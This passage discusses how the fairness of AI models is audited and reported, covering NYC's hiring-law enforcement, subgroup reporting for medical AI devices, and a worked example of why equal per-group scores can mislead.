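In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, the department had more money and staff, and WilmerHale was advising companies to list their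 automated hiring tools, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement could produce more complete audits, but auditors would still not have to give intervals.

Reporting on subgroups is also sparse in medicine. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices that found information on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4% of them and reporting on age subgroups for fewer than 19%. These figures don't show how many companies tested subgroups without disclosing it.

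Bissoto and colleagues' own results are closer to the table proposed here. For each subgroup, they give the number of images, four scores and an interval for each score. The intervals are needed because the number of images can be a poor guide to precision. Recall was 39%, give or take 25 points, for 1,696 images of people with a collapsed lung, while the margin was 6 points for 1,164 images of Black patients. Their table counts images rather than patients, so readers can't tell how many people are in each group.

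### Why equal scores can mislead

A table of scores isn't enough to determine whether a model is fair, even with thousands of people in every row. Pfohl and colleagues show that equal scores are an unreliable measure of fairness, because the best achievable score can differ between groups.

Suppose some recordings are clear and others are ambiguous, and that the best possible model gets 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the ambiguous ones right, whoever is in them.

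| Group | Clear recordings | Ambiguous recordings | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without glasses | 90% | 10% | 91.5% |
| With glasses | 60% | 40% | 81% |

The model gives identical recordings the same output, but its accuracy is 10.5 points lower for the wearers than for everyone else. No model can do better for the wearers with these recordings, so the developer could make the scores equal only by making the model worse for everyone else.

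Equal scores can also hide a model that serves one group badly. Suppose students without glasses mostly study in dark rooms, so the best achievable accuracy is 85% for them and 95% for students with glasses. A model that is 85% accurate for both groups looks fair, but its accuracy for students with glasses is ten points lower than it could be.

Recall and specificity have the same problem. Pfohl and colleagues consider two groups that differ only in how common the outcome is. A model that can't tell the groups apart will have the same recall and specificity for both. If it can tell them apart, and glasses wearers' minds wander less often, the most accurate model will require stronger evidence to flag a wearer, so its recall will tend to be lower for wearers and its specificity higher. The glasses features in the attention study give a model the information to do this.

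One property does hold for the best possible model in every situation compared that has no selection bias, provided the model is given each person's group. Among recordings it gives the same probability of mind wandering, the same share are truly positive in each group. Checking this is also useful, but it takes even more people than a single score because each group's recordings must be divided by predicted probability.

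Pfohl and colleagues suggest stating what is thought to cause the differences between groups and adding comparisons that control for those causes, rather than giving up separate scores. In the example with clear and ambiguous recordings, weighting the wearers' recordings to have the same mix as everyone else's would raise the wearers' accuracy from 81% to 91.5% and close the gap.

Whether that adjustment is appropriate depends on why the wearers' recordings are ambiguous. If wearers happen to own worse webcams, the adjusted score rightly shows that glasses are not the problem. If reflections on their glasses make the recordings ambiguous, the adjustment removes the effect that the test was meant to measure. Either way, wearers will get wrong answers 19% of the time, so the report should give the unadjusted score too.
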